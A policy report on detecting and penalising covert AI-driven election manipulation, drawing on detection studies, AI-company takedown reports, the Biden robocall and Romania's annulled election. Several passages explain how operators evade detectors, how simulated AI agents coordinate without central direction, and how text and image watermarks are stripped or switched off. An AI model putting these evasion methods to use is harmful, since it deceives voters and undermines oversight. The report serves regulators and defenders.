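*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detection methods on real posts from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, to which the researchers added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed the campaign's claim. The researchers could score each method because they knew which channels were fake, which almost nobody does on a real platform.

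| What the detector looks for | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy and paste | Each channel rewords the claim |
| The same link within an hour | Posts carry a shared link | The operator drops the link |
| Posts at the same moments | Channels post within five minutes of each other | The operator spreads the posts over six hours |
| Similar meaning, in English or Russian | Each channel pushes the claim four times a day | Each channel pushes a vague claim once a day |

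The detector that compared meanings did well against the louder campaigns, even when half the channels were in Russian. Against the quiet ones, at most about one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was fake.

A detector can limit a campaign without finding it, because an operator who posts less to avoid detection gets fewer messages to voters. Schroeder and colleagues want roughly this from technical defences, which they expect to make manipulation costlier and riskier but not impossible.

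Investigators can also look at what an account does instead of what it writes. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared 99 Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit with about 12,000 ordinary users. The agency's accounts were twice as likely to post again within a minute, and they often began by starting threads, while most newcomers begin by replying. Using an account's first three actions, a classifier based on behaviour scored 91.4% on a measure that balances missed fakes against false alarms, and one based on text scored 74.2%. With full histories, they scored 94.9% and 91.2%.

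These results are good, but they come from accounts that people ran between 2015 and 2018. Someone who has read the study could tell an AI persona to wait a few minutes and reply more often.

### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder and colleagues are most worried about swarms, which are groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from fake personas that people still largely direct, and notes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

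Such agents may be able to coordinate without central direction. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had ten AI agents promote a candidate among 40 simulated social media users. When the agents merely knew who their teammates were, they coordinated nearly as well as when they met regularly to vote on strategy. An investigator who looks for orders sent from a headquarters to its accounts might therefore find none.

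The agents did leave traces, since their posts grew more alike and they shared the same material. But simulations probably exaggerate this similarity. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis had AI agents play the ordinary Telegram channels too, those channels scored about 40 times higher than real ones on similarity of meaning. With the ordinary channels so alike, no detector could pick out the campaign. Posts on real platforms may also grow more alike as more people use AI to write them.

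### Operations that AI companies caught

AI companies sometimes see an influence operation while its operators are still building it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine that used Claude.

Anthropic traced the largest publisher among them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It ran about 70 fake local news sites, each paired with an account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on their stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, several of them posted nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic treated as a sign of coordination. Shared web hosting then tied the sites to a single operator. Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement.

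A second operation sold election manipulation in Malaysia. Anthropic found the operation through its own detection systems and linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Its platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used census and voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It "warmed up" each account with normal-looking activity before using it. The platform's own dashboards showed view counts in the millions, which Anthropic could not confirm.

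OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed on 8 October 2026. In one of its two cases, operators who appeared to be in Iran used seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also drafted internal reports with ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see the operation from the inside. Their mass-produced social media comments got little attention.

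The other case was a Russian operation behind a think tank called the Social Research Center. Its staff in Latin America were real people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for.

The French and Malaysian networks easily exceed the draft rule's limit of 50 fake accounts, but the Iranian operation placed articles in real publications using seven fake people. Also counting articles placed with news outlets under invented names could close part of this gap. But the Iranian operation's articles were about the US–Iran conflict, and the purpose gate would still exclude any that weren't tied to a vote or a bill.

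The companies' reports are valuable evidence, but they don't reliably show how common such operations are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it can't follow an operation once the material leaves Claude. It found one of the nine cases, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from outside investigators. The companies also have interests of their own. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was not neutral in exposing foreign accounts that opposed American data centres, because it was raising money to build such centres. When companies publish the web addresses and account names, other researchers can check their claims.

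### Grading an operation's reach

Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. In outline, its six categories are:

1. The material stays on one platform, in one community.
2. It appears on several platforms without reaching a real audience, or reaches one on a single platform.
3. It reaches real audiences on several platforms.
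4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people pass it on.
6. It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or to a call for violence.

Anthropic put the French and Malaysian operations in Category 2. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Iranian comments in Category 2, the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the Russian operation in Category 5. The Russian operation was the first OpenAI had disrupted at that level. OpenAI also warned that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

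The scale lets investigators compare cases quickly, but it is too loosely defined to trigger legal action. Anthropic rated a one-man fake news operation in Bangladesh Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. That sounds like Category 2 under the original definitions. OpenAI had to revisit an earlier Category 3 rating because it was based largely on "information partnerships" that were probably fictional.

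Follower counts can also mislead. In another case, one account had 17,000 followers, but OpenAI thought the operators had probably taken over an abandoned account along with its followers.

The scale measures how far material travelled, so a high grade doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind, and an operation with a low grade can still do harm. Before the midterms, accounts from Spamouflage, a long-running network linked to China, posed as American voters. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told the Associated Press there was "no chance" of the network tipping any real political conversation, but added that it had been more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad into silence (Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

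### Why a good detector mostly flags real people

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of the real accounts. It therefore flags 900 fakes and 9,990 real people, because 1% of 999,000 is 9,990. The share of flagged accounts that are fake is

900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

This is the base-rate problem. When fakes are rare, even a small error rate among real people produces more false hits than true ones.

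Published test results can hide the problem. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes a collection of accounts that researchers use for testing, with 1,140 coordinated bots and 1,140 people. The same detector would flag 1,026 of these bots and about 11 of the people, so 99% of its flags would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% to a regulator, even though only 8% of the detector's flags would be correct on the platform.

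If a stricter detector wrongly flagged one real account in 10,000 and still caught 90% of the fakes, about 90% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Another option is to run a second test on the accounts the original detector flagged. If the second test had the same error rates as the original and its errors were independent, 810 fakes and about 100 real people would still be flagged, so about 89% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

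That condition is hard to meet. Two channels that relay the same news agency will post similar text at similar times, so tests of wording and timing will tend to flag the same innocent channels. Checking for a shared payment card is a much better second test, because relaying the same news doesn't lead two channels to use the same card.

Detectors can also wrongly flag some political groups more often than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the fake channels in a quiet campaign. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 17% of the real channels. The rate was 30% for "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% for those aligned with Iran, but 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones. During the war of June 2025, a detector based on shared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). With so few Israeli channels, the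 exact rates mean little. But a regulator who fined people based on such scores could punish one political community because its members quote the same sources.

### From a flag to a penalty

The regulator should therefore treat a flag only as grounds for opening an inquiry. To penalise someone under the draft rule, it would need evidence that one operator controls the accounts, that the accounts represent people who don't exist, and that the operator is trying to influence a vote or a bill.

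Investigators need to move quickly at the start, because platforms remove evidence when they take down covert accounts. Alethea estimates that Doppelgänger's accounts produced 150,000 quote-posts in three days. By 10 October, only about 38,000 of them were still visible on the original posts, because X had suspended accounts. The ban should require platforms to keep a copy of what they take down, along with the login, device and payment records, until the regulator decides whether to investigate.

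The account holders then need a chance to answer in private. A dissident who uses a false name may have good reason to fear exposure, and could show an independent official that she is a real person without the platform or the public learning who she is. Real supporters who merely repeat a campaign's message also need protection. In the simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels the detector wrongly flagged had seen the campaign's claim and repeated it.

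Even proof that an account is part of a network may not show who is to blame. Graphika, a firm that tracks online networks, found an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but now posted divisive material about the US. Graphika couldn't tell whether the owner had sold the account or someone had stolen it. An owner whose account was stolen shouldn't face a penalty, and neither should the Social Research Center's employees if they did honest research for an employer who lied to them.

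The last step is to identify the client. Anthropic could name the French agency but could not confirm who had commissioned its articles. Confirming that would take contracts and bank records, and a court order to get them.

### What platforms must show outsiders

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders the most ways to check a platform. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, the companies running these services must assess how they could harm elections, including through fake accounts, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. An independent auditor must check their compliance at least once a year. The companies publish the risk assessment and the audit report but may remove confidential material.

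They must also keep a searchable library of all advertisements, showing each one's sponsor, payer, dates, main targeting criteria and number of people reached. Each advertisement stays there for a year after it last runs. Researchers who meet certain conditions can study public posts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data, which could include the account records that detection studies usually lack.

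The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million after a two-year investigation. Two of the three reasons were that X's advertising library lacked basic information, such as who had paid for an ad, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The fine shows that the rules can be enforced, though slowly. Weeks before the fine, the Commission had reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get data.

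The Act has also been slow to help during elections. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election on 6 December 2024 after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The Commission opened its case against TikTok eleven days later, on 17 December. Telegram reported 41 million users in the EU in early 2024, just under the threshold for the Act's strictest duties.

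Each platform chooses and pays the auditor for its yearly audit, so these audits have the same weakness that audits of AI companies would have if the companies ran them. The advertising library covers only advertisements, so it wouldn't contain Doppelgänger's posts or the rail chatbot's conversations.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Meta and Google run their American political ad libraries largely by choice. In August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill to give vetted researchers access to platforms' data, has never passed. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, which left more of the searching to private firms and universities.

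States can fill part of the gap. Washington State requires sellers of political advertisements to give details of the ads to anyone who asks, and a judge fined Meta almost $25 million in 2022 for failing to do so. But in 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from enforcing a similar law against newspapers, on free speech grounds. An American law would be safer from such a challenge if it put the main duty on the campaigns that buy the messages.

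### What a campaign could keep

Campaigns already keep financial records. US federal committees must keep theirs for three years, and they itemise payments to suppliers. An investigator might learn from these records that a campaign paid a texting firm $40,000, but not what the firm's chatbot told voters.

For any chatbot above the registration threshold, the ban could require the campaign to keep:

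- every conversation, with the time of each message and a note of whether a person or the software wrote it
- each version of the chatbot's instructions, with the dates it was in use and the name of whoever approved it
- the name and version of the AI model
- contracts and invoices from everyone who supplied the software, the phone numbers or the voter lists
- the criteria for choosing which voters to contact

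If conversations averaged 20 messages of 200 characters each, an archive of 25,000 conversations would take up about 100 megabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. An inspector could read a random sample of a few hundred conversations instead of the whole archive.

A dishonest campaign could delete the worst conversations from its archive before handing it over. The inspector can catch this by comparing the archive with other companies' records. If the phone company carried messages to 25,000 people but the archive contains only 18,000 conversations, the campaign has to explain the difference. American phone carriers already require organisations to register before sending bulk texts, so the inspector would know where to ask.

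The archive also puts voters at risk, because it records what thousands of named people said about politics, and sometimes about their health or money. The campaign should store names and phone numbers separately from the conversations, and the inspector should normally see only the conversations. Campaigns would have a reason to build files on voters if they could reuse the archive, so the law should forbid them from using it to target the same people again. It should also require them to delete the archive once the deadline for challenging the election has passed and no investigation is open.

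### Labels and watermarks

Legislators often hope that labels or records attached to AI material will identify it. The simplest is a visible label, which anyone can crop out. Another is a signed record of how the file was made. The leading standard for such records, Content Credentials, works only if every service that handles the file preserves the record. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. That year, California passed a law that will forbid large platforms, starting in 2027, from knowingly stripping such records.

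A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when the record is lost. For text, one common method uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves at every step, and makes the model favour green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

In 100 words of ordinary text, about 50 will be green by chance. If a post of that length has 70, it almost certainly carries the watermark, because only about one ordinary post in 25,000 has that many. If the operator then has another model reword the post and the count drops to 55, the count is no longer good evidence of a watermark, because nearly one ordinary post in five has at least that many.

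Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) found that after people had heavily reworded a watermarked text, a detector needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, to recognise it. A fake news article could be long enough, but most social media posts and campaign texts are far too short.

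Image watermarks survive cropping and compression better but can fail against a deliberate attack. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to watermarked pictures and had an AI model rebuild them. This removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks made with one method that had resisted simpler attacks.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. These marks will help with careless users and with honest material that people copy out of context, but much less with covert networks. The operators Anthropic describes asked Claude to remove the signs of automated writing and stripped metadata from their files, and someone who runs an open-weight model can switch its watermark off. Even when investigators find a watermark, it shows only that somebody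 used AI, as thousands of lawful campaigns now do, and they still have to find out who was secretly running the account.

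## Enforcing the ban: who answers, how fast and with what penalty

Investigators can identify the person behind an operation and obtain a confession but still fail to punish anyone effectively, as happened after the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script in which President Biden seemed to ask Democrats to skip New Hampshire's primary on 23 January 2024. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) penalty decision, describes what happened next. Kramer emailed the script to a New Orleans magician on the Saturday morning before the vote. The magician cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software and sent back two recordings a little over an hour later, for $150.

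On Sunday evening, a calling company dialled 9,581 numbers in about an hour. The voice told people to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

The FCC fined Kramer under a law against displaying a false phone number with intent to defraud or cause harm. It set a base penalty of $1,000 per call, doubled it because the conduct was serious, and applied it to the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, for a total of $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls onto the phone network, faced a proposed fine of $2 million. It settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

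State prosecutors were less successful. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts that reached it. According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), Kramer argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary, which the national party had not approved, was a meaningless straw poll. His lawyers added that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate.

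Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued Kramer. He didn't appear in court, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay the voters $7,500 each and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He told the Associated Press that he would pay neither the judgment nor the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

A person fined by the FCC may never have to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that an FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins, before a jury if the defendant wants one. The department has five years from the FCC's order to sue, and the fine accrues no interest in the meantime.

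The FCC's rule still suited the case better than the state's laws did, because anyone could check whose number the calls displayed, while it was debatable whether Biden counted as a candidate. This gives only modest support to a concealment test, since Kramer never answered the FCC's charges and no jury has heard them.

Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. That is hard to reconcile with the magician's account that Kramer said nobody could trace the calls, or with Kramer's silence until the magician went public a month later. Other defendants will also claim they were warning people, and the draft rule exempts genuine academic research. Researchers should have to register an experiment before it starts, so that nobody can falsely claim afterwards that they were running one.

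The case also shows a gap in the draft rule, whose scale gate would have excluded Kramer's operation. He made fewer than 10,000 calls, the recording couldn't converse with the people he called, and the operation almost certainly cost far less than $100,000. The ban should therefore cover deliberate lies about how to vote at any scale, since honest campaigners have no reason to tell them.

### Who should answer, and for what

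At least six people and companies were involved in the robocall. Kramer said that neither the magician nor the calling company knew what he was planning. A law that punished all of them equally would be unjust, but punishing only the person who launched it would leave the client unpunished.

| Who | What they should answer for | What the regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Paymaster (whoever funds the operation) | Ordering or funding a forbidden operation | That they knew about the lie or the concealment |
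| Deployer | Running the operation | The same |
| Deployer | Leaving out a required notice or failing to keep records | Only the omission |
| Provider | Secretly steering its own assistant, or continuing to serve a customer after a specific warning | That it knew |
| Platform or phone company | Ignoring an order to preserve records or stop a named operation | That it received the order and didn't comply |

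Gardner and Cleland recommend focusing on campaigns and paid consultants. This would protect ordinary users, but it could miss the construction firm behind the rail chatbot. Anyone who pays for large-scale AI political manipulation should be liable, whatever they call themselves.

Providers' liability is the hardest to settle. They are attractive targets for enforcement because they have money and can build in safeguards. A company that sells voice cloning can reasonably block requests to copy a president's voice. But if a company that hosts a text model were liable whenever a customer hid a sponsor from it, it would probably refuse all political work, and honest campaigns would lose access to the model too.

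Gardner and Cleland want proof that a speaker knew a statement was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. That standard is right for a crime but would be too strict for an order to add a missing notice, which does the deployer very little harm if the regulator is mistaken.

Intent is easier to prove than it sounds, provided the law doesn't also require proof that the deception worked. The FCC had to show a false statement about something important, knowledge that it was false, and intent to deceive, but not that any voter had stayed home. Kramer's emails and an interview he gave supplied most of the evidence, including his remark that "I don't do anything by accident".

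### Deciding before the vote

The calls ended less than two days before the polls opened. The person whose number Kramer had spoofed reported them on Monday morning, but the FCC issued its order to Lingo two weeks after the primary. The fine came eight months after the primary, and the verdict came 17 months after it.

On that Monday, a penalty would have been useless and there were no more calls to stop. The state could only tell voters that the message was fake. A ban should therefore separate urgent decisions from those that can wait:

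- Within hours, the regulator orders companies to preserve their records, and publishes a correction if an official document settles the matter, as it does for a polling date.
- Within a day or two, a judge hears both sides and decides whether to stop an operation. The order expires soon after the vote unless the judge renews it.
- After the vote, a court decides on fines and criminal charges at its normal pace.

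Judges make mistakes when they must rule this quickly, as Polish courts did when they had 24 hours to rule on election material. The judge should therefore decide only narrow questions at first, such as whether the sponsor's name is missing, and leave motives until later.

In the United States, the regulator also needs the power to take its own cases to court. Under the FCC's system, the Justice Department decides whether to sue, so a president's appointees could let an ally's fine lapse. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can authorize an agency to bring such cases itself.

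### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further than a fine when it annulled the first round of a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had won the round on 24 November 2024 with nearly 23% of the vote. Two other candidates asked the court to annul it. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Declassified intelligence files about the campaign became public two days later, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the round on its own initiative.

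The annulment voided the run-off ballots that nearly 48,000 Romanians abroad had already cast, according to *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*.

The files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became much more active in the two weeks before the first round. VSquare adds that 797 accounts created in 2016 had been largely inactive until 11 November. Each account used its own internet address, which made the network harder to detect, and the operators coordinated mainly on Telegram. The court concluded that someone had manipulated voters by covertly using digital technology and AI, and that undeclared money had paid for campaigning.

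Georgescu's campaign declared no funding, while prosecutors have data on €1 million paid by a businessman, Bogdan Peschir. The current president, Nicușor Dan, has estimated that the campaign could have benefited from €20 million (Romania Insider's *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*). Nobody has publicly accounted for the difference between the €1 million and the €20 million.

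Evidence of foreign involvement grew after the annulment. In September 2025 the general prosecutor, Alex Florența, described a large Russian operation that used bots and trolls (*Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, Romania Insider, 2025). According to the prosecutor's report, as summarised in *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election* (Green European Journal, 2026), the operators allegedly ran more than 2,000 Facebook pages, used AI-generated content and copied trusted news sites. They built receptive audiences, then turned them towards Georgescu as the vote approached.

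But neither the prosecutor nor the court showed how many votes this changed, or why a milder measure would not have been enough. In March 2026 an appeal court ruled that investigators had unlawfully obtained much of the evidence in the criminal case against Georgescu, according to Brussels Signal's *Romanian court says evidence against Georgescu ‘obtained unlawfully’* (2026).

A government that cancels an election should be able to publish its reasons in less than two years, but the official explanation for this annulment is still changing. On 27 November 2026, Nicușor Dan said that the court had annulled the vote over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu (2026), *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*). He then clarified that the decision was not based directly on Russian interference, but that this didn't mean Russia had not tried to interfere (ACTMedia (2026), *Decision to annul elections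 was not based directly on Russian interference*). Less than a week later, he said a long-promised report would set out Georgescu's Russian connections (Ionescu and Dinu (2026), *Nicușor Dan*).

### Whether a breach may have affected the result

Courts hearing an election petition, a legal challenge to a result, have long asked whether a breach of the rules may have affected the outcome. The test works well when somebody can count the affected votes. In a London council election in 1973, officials had to reject 44 ballot papers because polling staff had forgotten to stamp them. The winner led by 11 votes but would have lost by seven if those papers had counted. The Court of Appeal declared the election void in *Morgan v Simpson*.

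Persuasion and deception leave no paper record of the votes they change. In 2013 a Canadian judge found that somebody had tried to suppress votes in the 2011 federal election with misleading calls about polling places. The judge still let the results stand in the six challenged districts, because the evidence did not show that the calls had changed those results.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reviewed the test seven weeks after the Romanian decision. Under its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), a court can cancel results only if the facts are clearly established and the breaches were so significant that they may have influenced the outcome. The Commission expressly rejects requiring proof of a direct effect as too high a hurdle, so the Green European Journal misreads the standard when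 it says such proof is needed.

Countries differ on how likely it must be that a breach affected the result. The Venice Commission reads the laws of Norway and Romania as requiring that the breach more likely than not did so. In Estonia and South Korea, a possible effect can be enough. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off in 2016 without evidence that anyone had manipulated the count, because officials had broken rules designed to prevent manipulation.

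These differences would decide a case about the rail chatbot. Suppose yes won the referendum by 500 votes. If the chatbot worked as well as it would in a paid survey, it switched about 330 votes from no to yes and moved the margin by 660, so no would have won without it. With the discounts that campaign practitioners suggested for real life, it switched between 3 and 200 votes, and yes would have won anyway. On this evidence, a court that needs only a possibility that the chatbot changed the result could annul the referendum, but a court that needs a probability couldn't.

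Romania appears to have the stricter standard, but according to the Green European Journal, its court did not try to show how the breaches affected the outcome. The Venice Commission declined to judge that decision, but it recommends that courts hear the affected candidates, identify each violation and the evidence for it, and never rely on classified intelligence alone. It also doubts that the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election, though breaches of campaign finance and transparency rules could. A ban on concealment would therefore give a court a stronger basis for annulment than a ban on persuasive or misleading content.

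### Which remedies can be undone

An enforcer who has to act on thin evidence should prefer a remedy that it can take back.

| Remedy | When it helps | If the decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Hours before a vote, to correct a false date or name a hidden sponsor | The regulator can publish a correction, but some voters will see only the first notice |
| Takedown order | While a covert network is still posting | The platform can restore the posts, but not the days of campaigning |
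| Suspended access to a model | When a deployer ignores an order | The provider can restore access at once, but the missed conversations are gone |
| Fine | After the vote | The state can repay it with interest |
| Annulment | When breaches were grave enough that the result may be wrong | Nobody can restore the original election |

A public notice is usually the best first step. It removes no speech and gives opponents something to answer. Regulators should still be careful, because a false official statement that a campaign has deceived voters can do more damage than a fine.

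Takedown orders suit fake accounts better than real people. If a real campaign has left out its sponsor's name, it can fix the problem by adding the name. Suspensions of access to a model should also be narrow. If a campaign uses one account for both its voter chatbot and its payroll, the provider can switch off only the chatbot.

Fines tied to turnover, a company's yearly sales, work for large companies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking its bans, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with sales of €200,000 would face at most €14,000. A client that hired it could treat that as a business expense. A penalty per voter contacted, like the FCC's penalty per call, would deter such firms far more.

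Annulment also punishes voters who did nothing wrong, and a repeat vote can't fully recreate the original election. Stefan Hofmann, who heads the Romanian office of the German Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, told the Green European Journal that the authorities could have considered disqualifying Georgescu and letting the second round proceed. This would have preserved the votes for the other candidates, but the authorities would still have owed Georgescu's supporters proof that he had broken the law himself.

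In an IRES poll shortly after the annulment, 62% of Romanians called it a bad decision, and a CURS poll in January 2026 found Georgescu to be the country's most trusted political figure, at 36%. The annulment may not have caused his popularity, since he had already won the first round, but these results make it hard to argue that annulling an election restores trust. An AI ban should leave annulment to existing election law rather than make it a penalty.

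### Operators abroad

A fine does little to deter a bot farm in a country that won't collect it. American prosecutors have pursued foreign operators under laws on sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents. The Regulatory Review calls this reactive, case-by-case work that leaves most of the infrastructure in place.

The practical safeguard is to act through the domestic companies that a foreign operator relies on. Phone companies, advertising firms and web hosts can check who their customers are, as Lingo agreed to do, and a court can order them to cut off a named network. But the operator can hire a local company that looks respectable, or recruit people who don't know whom they work for. It can also buy new accounts and web addresses cheaply.

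Penalising the candidate whom the network supports would be a mistake unless the candidate knew about the network. Otherwise, a foreign government could get a politician disqualified by having 25,000 fake supporters praise them. The Venice Commission similarly warns that success online does not show that a candidate broke the rules.

### Models nobody can switch off

Suspending access does nothing against an open-weight model. Some drafters may therefore want to hold its publisher responsible, since publishers profit from wide use and can foresee some abuse. But publishers can't see who is using a model or recall it. They could avoid liability only by not publishing, which would also keep the model from researchers and honest campaigns.

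A narrower rule would be fairer. Publishers would answer for any political slant they secretly trained into a model, and anyone who knowingly adapts a model for a covert campaign would answer as a supplier. Companies that rent out computers to run open-weight models could preserve records when a court orders it.

None of this stops an operator with its own hardware. The enforcer has to catch that operator's messages when they reach a platform or phone network, usually after some voters have read them. Messages in private groups and encrypted apps are even harder to catch.

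### Governments that would misuse the ban

A ruling party could call an opponent's chatbot manipulative and have it switched off a week before the vote, which would serve the party's purpose even if it lost the court case after the election. It could also protect its own operation by never opening a case against it. The ban should therefore apply to ministries and state-owned companies on the same terms as everyone else.

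The usual safeguard is an independent electoral body with fixed terms and its own budget. But a party that wins several elections may eventually appoint all of the body's members. Dividing the seats between parties prevents this but can cause deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, and no party can hold more than three. Most important decisions need four votes, so either side can block a case.

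Court approval adds a check only if the judge is independent and hears more than the government's version. In Romania, the Constitutional Court itself began the case that annulled the 2024 presidential election, so no separate applicant had to prove that annulment was justified. The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, has said that she never felt direct political pressure (Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026)). That may well be true, but the public can't verify it. Published evidence and a hearing for the accused would have given people something to check. However, hearings take time, and any delay helps a covert operator.

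Equal-treatment reporting could reveal bias that no single case shows. The regulator would publish how many complaints it received about each party, how many it investigated, how long it took and what it ordered. The raw totals could mislead, because parties may behave differently. Republicans ran most of the AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms, so even a fair regulator enforcing a labelling rule would probably have opened more cases against them. A biased regulator could balance its totals by pursuing trivial complaints against the party it favours.

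A better check is to remove the party names from a sample of files and ask outside reviewers to decide the cases again. If they would have dropped half the cases against the opposition and almost none of those against the government, the regulator should have to explain the difference. Reviewers will often guess the party anyway, because it is hard to disguise whose tax plan a chatbot was defending. The review will also come too late to help a candidate who has already lost.
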